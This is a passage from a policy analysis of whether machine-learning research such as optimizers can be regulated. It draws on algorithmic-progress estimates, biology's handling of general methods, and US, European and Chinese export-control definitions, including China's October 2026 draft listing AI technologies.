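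Most of the rest seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, which widens its advantage. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, moving from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352× gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and everything else 2.6×, for a combined gain of about 3,360×, allowing for rounding. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total on that scale, and the Chinchilla correction for most of the remainder.

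These numbers are uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. Epoch AI calls it heroic. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain, which gives some support to the ranking but not to the totals. The result also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of the same modern design improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to an ordinary transformer.

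If the pattern holds, "larger players gain more from algorithms" (a heading in the paper). A developer training at 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only about 20× from algorithms over the whole period, less than hardware improved in ten years.

Progress comes from better data as well as better methods. Patel and Han trained models with every combination of the standard public recipe and the standard public dataset of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain and better recipes, including new optimizers and architectures, gave 3.7×. Both figures come from small models, which benefit more from clean data, so the gain from data may be smaller for large models. Millidge (2025) had already argued, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that most of the gains come from data. A rule on publishing optimizers and architectures would not cover a better way to filter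 web pages.

### Small contributions and close ones

These findings support a common argument against restricting general methods. A **diffuse hazard** is a harm to which a piece of work contributes only through many later steps and many other people's contributions. Adam contributed to the voice fraud in this way, as nearly every optimizer paper does to whatever harm AI causes. Each paper's share is small, somebody else would soon have found something similar, and people put the method to far more good uses than bad ones. On this view, a law should deal with the voice-cloning tool or the thief.

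But small contributions add up. Ten improvements of 1.3× each would multiply to almost 14× if they did not overlap. Environmental law regulates car exhaust even though no single car causes much of the smog. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about researchers who say that their paper adds little or that another group will publish it anyway. They think researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

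Small contributions to harm can add up, which is a good reason not to be complacent. But that doesn't give anyone a rule for restricting research. An inspector can measure one car's exhaust, and a limit on each car reduces the total without banning driving, but nobody can measure how much harm a new optimizer will add. If the whole field stopped publishing optimizers, it would also lose the better medical models and cheaper translation they make possible. Anyone drafting a rule would therefore have to find a smaller group of papers to restrict.

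Some contributions are large, and the transformer is the obvious candidate. Its importance would have been very hard to predict. Vaswani and colleagues tested it on translation and on parsing English grammar, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods that work well at scale can look modest in small experiments. Reviewers may be least able to recognize the importance of the papers that contribute most when those papers first appear.

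Other methods are closely tied to a harm for reasons that have little to do with size. Methods for training one model across many small sites could help a developer escape oversight that relies on finding large data centres. Methods for stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model help anyone who wants it to answer harmful requests. Both are general in the sense that they work on almost any model, but a drafter can still describe what they do, as the encryption rules described secrecy. Proposals to restrict general research by its expected effect on capabilities lack such a description. Both methods also have honest users. Universities may want to pool their machines, and safety testers remove safeguards to find out what a model could do without them.

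### Optimizers, PCR and CRISPR

Biology restricts dangerous research, as people who favour restrictions often point out, but it also has general methods. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA, and CRISPR lets a researcher cut a genome at a chosen point. Hospitals use PCR to diagnose infections, and someone building a dangerous virus would probably use it too. Neither the select agent list nor the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy includes PCR or CRISPR. The Adam optimizer is therefore better compared to PCR than to plague, which is more like a finished model with dangerous skills.

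Biology once restricted a general method. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Two years later the NIH issued guidelines on how securely laboratories had to contain each kind of experiment, and it relaxed them as experience showed the work was safer than people had feared. The guidelines covered laboratory conditions, and scientists remained free to publish the technique. The law has acted on particular uses of CRISPR. In 2019 a Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui for practising medicine illegally after he edited human embryos that became babies.

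So far the comparison with PCR favours leaving optimizers unrestricted, but it has two weak points. First, someone who has mastered PCR still needs a pathogen or its DNA, and governments can control access to both. Someone with a good optimizer needs data, much of which is free on the web, and compute, though they may need very little compute if another developer has released the weights of a capable model. Second, a better version of PCR doesn't make plague any deadlier, whereas a better optimizer produces a more capable model for the same money, and the extra capability may include hacking. Biology can leave its general methods unrestricted partly because access to pathogens and their DNA is controlled, and machine learning would need a similar control to do the same.

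### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication more systematically, by comparing how much it helps attackers do harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. The help to attackers depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or sharing it among themselves. It also depends on whether they can use the knowledge, which is affected by whether they read research, how much else they would need, and whether they can turn a defensive idea to offensive use. Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Releasing code also helps less skilled people, and releasing weights helps people who cannot afford to train a model.

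The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a defence once they know of the problem, whether a good defence exists, and how much it costs to put in place. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders once the maker has had time to act, because a programmer can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Publishing a flaw in physical locks helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps defenders even less, because the design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

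Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses that are hard to fix. An energy company executive was deceived by an imitation of a familiar voice, and no software update can stop people from trusting voices they know. Detection is only a partial answer. In tests with Grover, a model built to write fake news for research purposes, the articles that got past a detector were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. They count only deliberate misuse and leave out the wider benefits of science, so their conclusion doesn't by itself justify withholding a paper.

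The framework is much more informative about a voice-cloning tool than about Adam. The thieves could have used the tool, but an optimizer was no use to them without a speech system to train. The Goldilocks zone for an optimizer consists of engineers at smaller companies and government agencies, who can train models but don't invent training methods. Some of them might be attackers, while others are defenders who train fraud detectors with the same optimizer. Large internet platforms, which Shevlane and Dafoe expect to do much of the defending, could often have found the method themselves. Defenders also learn nothing from an optimizer paper about which attack to expect. Most of the framework's questions have no definite answer until somebody names an attack.

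Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to judge a line of research as a whole, because later work may remove the weaknesses of an early paper. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, critics objected that the model would be of little use for propaganda because users could not easily steer the text it wrote. Two other teams soon built models that users could steer. The advice is practical for GPT-2, since its line of research is text generation and the likely abuses are fairly clear. It is harder to apply to Adam, whose line of research includes speech synthesis, medical imaging, weather forecasting and GPT-2 itself.

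## How export control law defines controlled technology

Answering Shevlane and Dafoe's questions requires naming an attack. Export control officials instead list a piece of equipment, a material or a program, and then control the knowledge needed to make it.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines controlled technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and information that have both civilian and military uses. Separate State Department rules cover arms. Anyone who deliberately breaks the EAR can go to prison. Because the EAR cover information, they are probably the closest thing in existing law to a restriction on research.

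### From a listed item to the knowledge behind it

The bureau's Commerce Control List gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The letter in the code shows the kind of item: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. ECCN 2A226, for example, covers valves with a nominal size of at least 5 mm, a bellows seal, and a body made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. Uranium enrichment plants need such valves. An engineer can tell whether a valve is on the list by measuring it and reading its materials certificate.

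The EAR defines **technology** as information necessary for developing, producing, using, installing, maintaining or repairing an item. This information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a manual or a conversation. On its own, this definition would cover far too much, because the information needed to make a nickel valve includes school chemistry and ordinary welding.

The word "required" limits control to the part of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance or function. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product X that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together allow a manufacturer to reach only 399 MHz, and adding methods D and E gets the product to 400. D and E are therefore required technology, but A, B and C are not, even though nobody could make the product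 without them.

Finally, the exporter checks the entry's reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation, against the country of destination to determine whether the shipment needs a licence. An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry gets the label EAR99, and exporters can send it to most places without a licence. Exporters normally work this out themselves, though they can ask the bureau for a formal classification.

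### Running an optimizer through the steps

Suppose a company had invented the optimizer Muon and kept it secret, and one of its engineers wants to send a description to a colleague abroad. The description counts as technology only if it is necessary for making some item, and the obvious item is a trained model. The list has an entry for the weights of very large closed models, ECCN 4E091, though the bureau has stopped enforcing it, according to National Law Review. That entry doesn't cover methods for training the models, so the description of Muon falls under no entry on the list and is EAR99.

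A drafter could try to repair this by adding an entry for models above some level of hacking skill and then asking whether Muon is "required" to reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the level takes 10²⁵ FLOP with the older optimizer AdamW and half as much with Muon. A developer with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP available would need Muon, but one with 2 × 10²⁵ would not. The same description would therefore be required technology for one company and not for another, because a richer developer can buy more compute instead of using a better optimizer. In the bureau's example, methods A, B and C cannot exceed 399 MHz however much a manufacturer spends, so the answer is the same for every manufacturer.

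The question is harder still when progress comes from many small improvements. In the earlier example, ten improvements of 1.3× each multiply to almost 14× if they do not overlap. A developer who needs a gain of 8× to reach the listed level can do without any two of the ten, since the other eight still give about 8.2×, but not without three. No single improvement is therefore required, even though the developer needs at least eight of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that real improvements also overlap, so the contribution of each one depends on which others the developer already has.

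If officials nevertheless decided that Muon was required, the Portuguese model Tucano would depend on controlled technology, even though it has no unusual hacking skills. The definition allows different products to share required technology, and under the list's General Technology Note, that technology stays controlled even when someone applies it to an uncontrolled product.

Muon's code raises a separate question, because many software entries cover only programs "specially designed" for a listed purpose. The bureau illustrates the term with a garage door opener. Someone could use one to set off explosives by remote control, but it lacks a detonator's range and encoding, so it is not specially designed for that. The definition also excludes software developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind, if documents from the time show this. An optimizer fits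 this exclusion almost perfectly because it is a general-purpose tool.

So export control law does not restrict optimizers. This is a failure only for someone who wanted to restrict them, since the drafters of these definitions were trying to avoid controlling general knowledge.

### Published information and fundamental research

The analysis would have ended much earlier for the real Muon, because its inventors put it on the internet. Under the **published-information exclusion**, the EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This includes release through journals, libraries, open conferences and public websites. The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's editors and reviewers, at home or abroad, with the intention of publishing it if they accept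 it.

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets some further conditions. (The distinction that annoyed Philip Karn in 1994 survives in a note elsewhere in the rules, under which a printed book of encryption source code is exempt and the same code on a disk is not.) The other exception covers files for making a gun or its frame or receiver, if someone has posted them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Anyone who wants to use export law against published machine learning research would have to add a third exception. The existing two are very specific about what the file does, which would be easy to imitate for a working exploit and hard for a training method.

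The Export Administration Regulations exclude technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. But if a university or company decides to keep a result to itself, the result becomes subject to the regulations.

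The policy behind this exclusion dates from 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (**NSDD-189**). According to the National Academies, it bars the government from restricting how scientists conduct or publish unclassified, federally funded research unless a statute allows it. If officials think such research is dangerous, their normal remedy is to classify it.

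NSDD-189 grew out of the 1982 Corson report, which also described a grey area between open and secret work. Research fell into this area if the field was moving quickly from basic science to application, the work had direct military uses or concerned dual-use production techniques, sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit, and the United States was the only source or the other sources were equally careful. Michael Imperiale and David Relman revived the idea of a grey area for biology in a paper for the National Academies. The criteria give mixed results for Muon. Machine learning moves quickly, and an optimizer is a production technique, but nobody could have estimated Muon's military benefit in 2024. Chinese companies also publish their own training methods, so the United States is not the only source.

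Under the two exclusions, a researcher's decision to publish can remove EAR controls whatever the information is about, as Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers at Covington & Burling, told the National Academies. A company that keeps a listed production method secret needs a licence to explain it to a customer in China, but an academic who works out the same method can publish it worldwide. The lawyers also warned that stricter rules might lead researchers to publish without a voluntary security review. Excluding published information makes sense for goods and trade secrets, because a secret that is already out is no longer worth guarding. A rule on publishing research would have to apply at the point of publication, which is when the exclusion takes effect.

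### Deemed exports

Information can reach a foreigner without crossing a border. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) therefore treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a **deemed export**. A conversation can count as a release, and so can showing someone a machine whose workings reveal the technology. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

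If the bureau listed a training method that a company kept secret, the company would need licences before some of its foreign engineers could read the code. American AI companies employ many foreign citizens, so the listing could affect work inside the companies more than it affects ordinary exports. The National Academies point out that export controls do not cover exchanges among American citizens within the country. An American who plans to misuse a method can therefore receive it from another American without a licence.

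### The European and British exceptions

The European Union and the United Kingdom control technology in much the same way, with lists that share most of their entries and the same idea of "required". Both have similar exceptions for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". Information is in the public domain when people can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and copyright does not count as such a restriction. The public domain exception is close to the American exclusion for published information.

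The research exceptions differ more. In the EU and UK, basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. The American definition of fundamental research depends on openness, so it includes applied engineering if the researchers intend to publish. Muon had a practical purpose, to train models more cheaply, so it probably would not be basic scientific research in the EU or UK, though it would be fundamental research in the United States. Once its inventors had posted it, the public domain exception would have covered it anyway.

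The gap matters when unpublished work concerns something on the list. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam was one of two that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court backed the government in 2013, partly because the work had a practical aim, but an appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. An American author submitting to a European journal has the explicit protection described above.

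Neither the EU nor the UK has a general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so a researcher at a French laboratory can normally explain listed technology to a Chinese colleague in the next office without an export licence, but may need one to send the same explanation to Shanghai.

### The 2018 notice

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security but not yet on its control list. That November, the department asked the public how it should define emerging technologies and offered 14 broad fields as examples. One was "artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning technology", which it divided into eleven items: neural networks and deep learning, evolutionary and genetic computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems,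 speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets.

The items on the bureau's list are of different kinds. Neural networks and reinforcement learning are methods. Computer vision is a research field that includes both medical imaging and missile guidance. Audio and video manipulation, for which the bureau gave voice cloning and deepfakes as examples, is an application that is fairly obviously open to abuse, and a chipset is a physical product. A drafter could probably write a usable entry for manipulation tools or chipsets. An entry for "neural networks and deep learning" would have covered the Muon optimizer, the Tucano language models for Portuguese, and email spam filters.

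Many of the comments from companies, universities and trade associations were hostile. Commenters complained that the fields were too broad to show what was under consideration. They also said that much of the knowledge was already public and that researchers in other countries had it, so a purely American control would mainly handicap Americans. Universities worried about foreign students and staff, who would have come under the deemed export rule, and asked the bureau to leave the fundamental research exclusion alone. The bureau had said in the notice that it did not intend to extend its authority to fundamental research, which removed most of the field's published work from the discussion.

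The objectors could point to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would stop it from spreading. Controls on neural networks would be hard to justify on any of these grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security has never put neural networks on the control list as a general category, but in 2022 it added advanced AI chips, which it defined by performance figures that a manufacturer can measure.

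### One program for satellite images

In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first control on machine learning software after the notice, and it was much narrower. *Addition of Software Specially Designed to Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export one kind of program to any country except Canada. The law firm Akin Gump told clients in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) that the bureau was still studying AI and machine learning more widely.

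The program trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to analyse pictures of the ground taken from above, or point clouds, which record the shape of a surface as a set of coordinates. To fall under the entry, it must be specially designed for this and do four things:

- It gives the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, so that it can extract examples of the object and examples of other things.
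- It adjusts the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
- It trains the network on both sets of examples.
- It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The rotation matters because a lorry seen from above can point in any direction, and a program that turns all the lorries the same way leaves the network with less to learn. Together, the four features describe a tool that would let an analyst who cannot program train a computer to find a particular vehicle in satellite photographs. An army would find that useful, and a city planner might too, but a company could tell from its own product documentation whether it sold such a tool.

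The control was workable because it named an application and then narrowed it by features. It did not cover convolutional networks in general, or Adam, the optimizer that might well have been used to train the network. Its narrowness also made it easy to avoid. According to WSGR, an American law firm, a program that lacked one of the four features was probably not covered, but separate programs that had all four when working together probably were. A developer who replaced the graphical interface with typed commands would have had a good case for exporting the program freely.

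The entry covered software but not the knowledge of how to build it, because the matching slot for technology, 0E521, was empty. A published program would also have been outside the EAR. A researcher could have posted the method and the code together, and the rule would have affected only companies that sold such software without publishing the code.

The bureau had put the software in a temporary class for items that no existing entry covers and that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. An entry in this class lasts a year, and the bureau may grant two one-year extensions if the government has proposed the same control to an international body. In this case, the government had proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export lists by consensus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification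 Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that because of the pandemic, Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The bureau used its second extension, which ran to 6 January 2023. Any further extension would have required a decision by the under secretary in charge of the bureau and a notice in the Federal Register.

In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still described the geospatial software's four features and gave 6 January 2023 as the date when the software would become EAR99 unless the bureau reissued or reclassified it. The supplement shows no amendments after January 2022. It also still includes an epoxy whose date passed in 2016, so being listed does not mean that a control is in force. The geospatial control has therefore almost certainly lapsed after three years without becoming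 permanent, though its wording is still a useful example of how to define a restriction.

### When a model's answer is the export

A newer argument applies these rules to what models write instead of how people build them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites its writers' earlier research, which argues that the output of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, can in some cases be controlled technology. The argument relies on existing definitions. Technology is information in any form, including text on a screen. If that text contains what is peculiarly responsible for making a listed item, it is required technology, whether a person or a model wrote it, and it has been released to any foreign person who reads it.

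Whether the EAR covers a model's output depends on the particular answer. Suppose a user asks how to make a valve that meets ECCN 2A226. General welding advice or an answer that repeats a published textbook is outside the EAR, but an answer that gives an unpublished solution to a manufacturing problem might be inside. Wrong instructions presumably don't count as information "necessary" for making anything. The same answer may need a licence for a reader in China but not for one in Canada, depending on the ECCN. It is also unclear who the exporter is, because the company chose to offer the model but the user chose the question, and both may be unaware that a technical answer is new.

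People who test models for dangerous abilities are the most likely to receive controlled information from them. Before releasing a model, a developer may ask experts to test whether it can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with breaking into computers, by pushing it to give the most dangerous answer it can. If the model gives controlled information to a tester who is a foreign citizen, the developer may have made an export without a licence, even though the model itself needs no licence. By the same reasoning, a British official at AISI who tests an American model in London could be receiving an export.

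A cautious developer could reserve such tests for American citizens and permanent residents, apply for licences in advance, or keep foreign staff away from unreleased models and the test logs. Each option would exclude some of the people who know the model best. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a published, risk-based system for vetting foreign employees, and notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum listed help with personnel vetting as one form of government support for AI companies.

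Ordinary users are harder to deal with, since few AI services know their customers' citizenship. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department briefly required licences for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, the company could not screen users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. A rule on individual answers would not require a shutdown, but a provider would still need to recognise a controlled answer as the model writes it. Providers already filter for help with weapons, but an export control filter would have to cover the whole control list, which is mostly about items such as valves, lasers and machine tools.

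### Judging the approach by the five tests

| Test | Listed item plus "required" knowledge | Geospatial software, 2020 | A model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Yes for most products, no for an optimizer | Yes, from the four features | Poorly; nobody knows what users will ask |
| Catches what matters | Not once someone has published it | Partly; dropping a feature was probably enough | Partly; only if the item is on the list |
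| Spares what does not | Yes, very well | Yes | Yes in law, less so once providers filter |
| Lasts | Yes, with regular revision | No; three years | Probably; it does not depend on how models work |
| Can be checked | Yes for goods, rarely for conversations | Yes, by running the program | Only where someone keeps a record |

Export law is good at leaving harmless work unrestricted, unlike biology's 2026 policy and the "born secret" doctrine. Two of its provisions could be useful to people drafting rules outside trade law. The term "required" separates the last step towards a dangerous ability from the common knowledge it builds on, and the release for general-purpose software gives honest programmers an exemption to cite. Both provisions work only once someone has decided which finished items are dangerous, and they don't help with that decision.

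For a research regulator, export control law leaves a large gap. Most machine learning research is published, and publication takes information out of the EAR. A company's secret method can be subject to control, but only if it belongs to a listed item, and few AI companies will have such a method. Treating a model's answers as exports closes part of the gap, because the rules then apply when the model's general ability is turned into specific help. This works only while the model stays on its developer's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can ask it about valves in private, and no provider will have a log for an inspector to read.

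## China's 2026 proposal to list AI technologies

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their strongest models. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed requiring a licence to export such weights. Unlike the American control list, the draft also names methods for training models.

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, which dates from 2001. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern solar panels and biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies. To export restricted ones, they need a letter of intent before serious negotiations and then a licence, according to National Law Review (2026). In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibitions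 and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

### A draft with one part in force

The ministries took comments until 15 November and had apparently not issued a final version by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a 1 December note from the Korean law firm Yulchon, describes the final scope as still to be determined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the text as a proposal.

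The catalogue's last broad revision took nearly a year. China's Ministry of Commerce's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022) opened it to comment on 30 December 2022. The final text, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于公布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2023), came out and took effect on 21 December 2023. The revision mostly shortened the catalogue, with 32 proposed deletions and seven additions.

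One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect at once. Until the final list appears, exporters must register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. A company has to register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. The company doesn't have to wait for approval after registering, but it must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list.

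ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, finds no earlier revision that came with interim registration, and suggests that the ministries want better data before deciding what to license. It traces the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

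### The entry for large models

The broadest entry covers the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk, it includes weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture design, and techniques for optimizing training and accelerating inference (running a trained model). Optimizers such as Muon are training techniques, and FlashAttention speeds up both training and inference.

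These techniques need a licence only if they belong to a model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten at the time of export. The ministries listed general methods without having to define them, because they defined the model instead. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a company can export core technology by sending a technique abroad without the model.

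No released Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October 2026, according to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the largest. The threshold comes from American rules, and Chinese companies have less compute than American ones. Many Chinese companies reduce the compute they need with a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Kimi K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would have taken about 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold, if all its weights had been active.

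An unusually good optimizer also lowers the count, which could keep both the model and the optimizer off the list. Most laboratories would probably use the saving to train a larger model, but one that wanted to stay below the threshold could easily do so with such an optimizer.

Four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. ChinaTalk notes that a parameter threshold suits mixture-of-experts models better than a compute threshold does. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B's name indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. At six operations per active parameter per token, it would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, more than eleven times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on.

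Developers also choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay below the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion or by splitting the work between two smaller models. A badly trained model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence, while a better one just below the threshold might not. As models grow, the condition will cover more of them. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai (the company behind GLM-5) all have models near or above a trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass 2 trillion.

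Nobody can say how many models met the top-ten condition, because the draft doesn't name a ranking. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad. These may measure overall performance, specialised abilities, number of user calls, safety, training efficiency or something else. If there were twenty such rankings, up to 200 models could be in a global top ten. A company could cite a ranking that places its model eleventh, while an official cites one that places it ninth. Rankings by user calls could include a cheap, popular model of modest ability, and rankings by training efficiency could include a small model. New optimizers improve training efficiency, so they could also move a model into the top ten.

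### Narrower entries

Other entries cover particular abilities or uses. The table draws on National Law Review, Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), which describes the AI entries.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | Meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
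| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | Meets set benchmarks |
| AI agents that plan tasks, use tools or work together | Licence; prohibited if meant mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Thresholds for depth of task, accuracy and success rate |
| Detection of AI-generated media | Licence; prohibited if used mainly for the security of China's cross-border network data | 98% accuracy and recall for a licence, 95% for the prohibition |
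| Models trained on "important data" and offered as services | Licence | Exempt if the data was lawfully public, or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and met further conditions |
| Models trained on "core data" and offered as services | Prohibited | Any such model |
| Techniques for connecting and scheduling clusters of AI chips | Licence | More than 10,000 chips, plus set thresholds |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, and recall is the share of fakes that it catches. Both detection figures are easy to check on a fixed set of examples, but they depend heavily on which fakes the examiner chooses. A detector might score 98% against last year's video generators and much less against new ones, so it could leave the list without being modified.

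The two data entries may apply even when no data leaves China. In an example from Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a company that trains a model on important data inside China and sends only the weights to a foreign customer may still need a licence. The 0.1% allowance is quite generous for a large model. If the ministries measured it in tokens, it would be 15.5 billion for a training set the size of Kimi K2's. To qualify, the developer would also have to show that the data had not substantially improved core research abilities in its field, that the model would not reproduce the data, and that suitable safeguards were in place.

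Unlike the draft's treatment of other general methods, its entry for clusters doesn't depend on a listed model. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan trained its open-weight LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the large-model entry. But Meituan would still need a licence to export its unpublished techniques for keeping such a cluster running if they meet the cluster entry's other thresholds.

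The malicious-code entry, by contrast, describes a hazard tied to a specific application. The entry for vulnerability discovery is similar, but the ministries propose only to require a licence for it, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal link this milder treatment to its use in defence. For example, a bank checking its own software for flaws needs the same tool as a thief trying to break in.

### Public technology and use at a distance

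All the AI entries exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes, much like the American exclusion for published information. Muon could therefore still be exported, even as part of a very large Chinese model.

The large-model controls also exclude remote use of a model. The ministry told the press that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reprinted its answers in full. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an API, an app or a website receives only the model's answers. The ministry's position is therefore almost opposite to that of the American writers who argue that an answer can itself be an export.

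A company would need a licence to run the model on a server abroad, because the weights have to leave China, though it might get an automatic one if the weights stay on its own overseas cloud. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" deployment on a user's device. National Law Review points out that nobody has defined the word, and a phone that runs a compressed model holds weights too.

Officials grant an **automatic licence** more or less as soon as the exporter files for it. The ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source release of restricted AI technology, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, having chips manufactured abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The proposal does not yet include the procedures or eligibility criteria. Prohibited technologies would not qualify.

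### A laboratory with a new method

Suppose a laboratory in China has invented an optimizer and wants to publish it for the first time. If it has used the optimizer only on small models, the large-model entry probably doesn't apply, and the laboratory can publish as before. The main doubt is whether one of those models ranks in the top ten for something like training efficiency.

If the laboratory developed the optimizer while training an unreleased model of 2.8 trillion parameters, the same formula becomes part of that model's core technology. The public-domain exclusion doesn't apply because, according to National Law Review, a first release is not "already public". The laboratory would need a licence, presumably an automatic one.

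The American exclusion is simpler because the decision to publish is enough to qualify for it. Under the Chinese draft, the authorities would learn of a covered method before the public did. Even if they approved every filing within minutes, they would have a chance to refuse.

The proposal doesn't clearly cover papers published without code. The ministry offers automatic licences for open-source release, but mentions academic papers only as one way technology may already have become public. Read literally, neither provision covers a paper that discloses a technology for the first time. The ministry probably doesn't mean to make papers harder to publish than code, but the final text should make this clear. It should also cover manuscripts sent to foreign journals, since reviewers see them before the public does.

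If the laboratory publishes its optimizer before training the giant model, the method is already public and stays outside the list. The same is true if a group in Canada publishes the idea first. Laboratories therefore have a reason to publish early, which is unusual for an export control. ChinaTalk sees a similar incentive for models, because companies can rush to release models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final.

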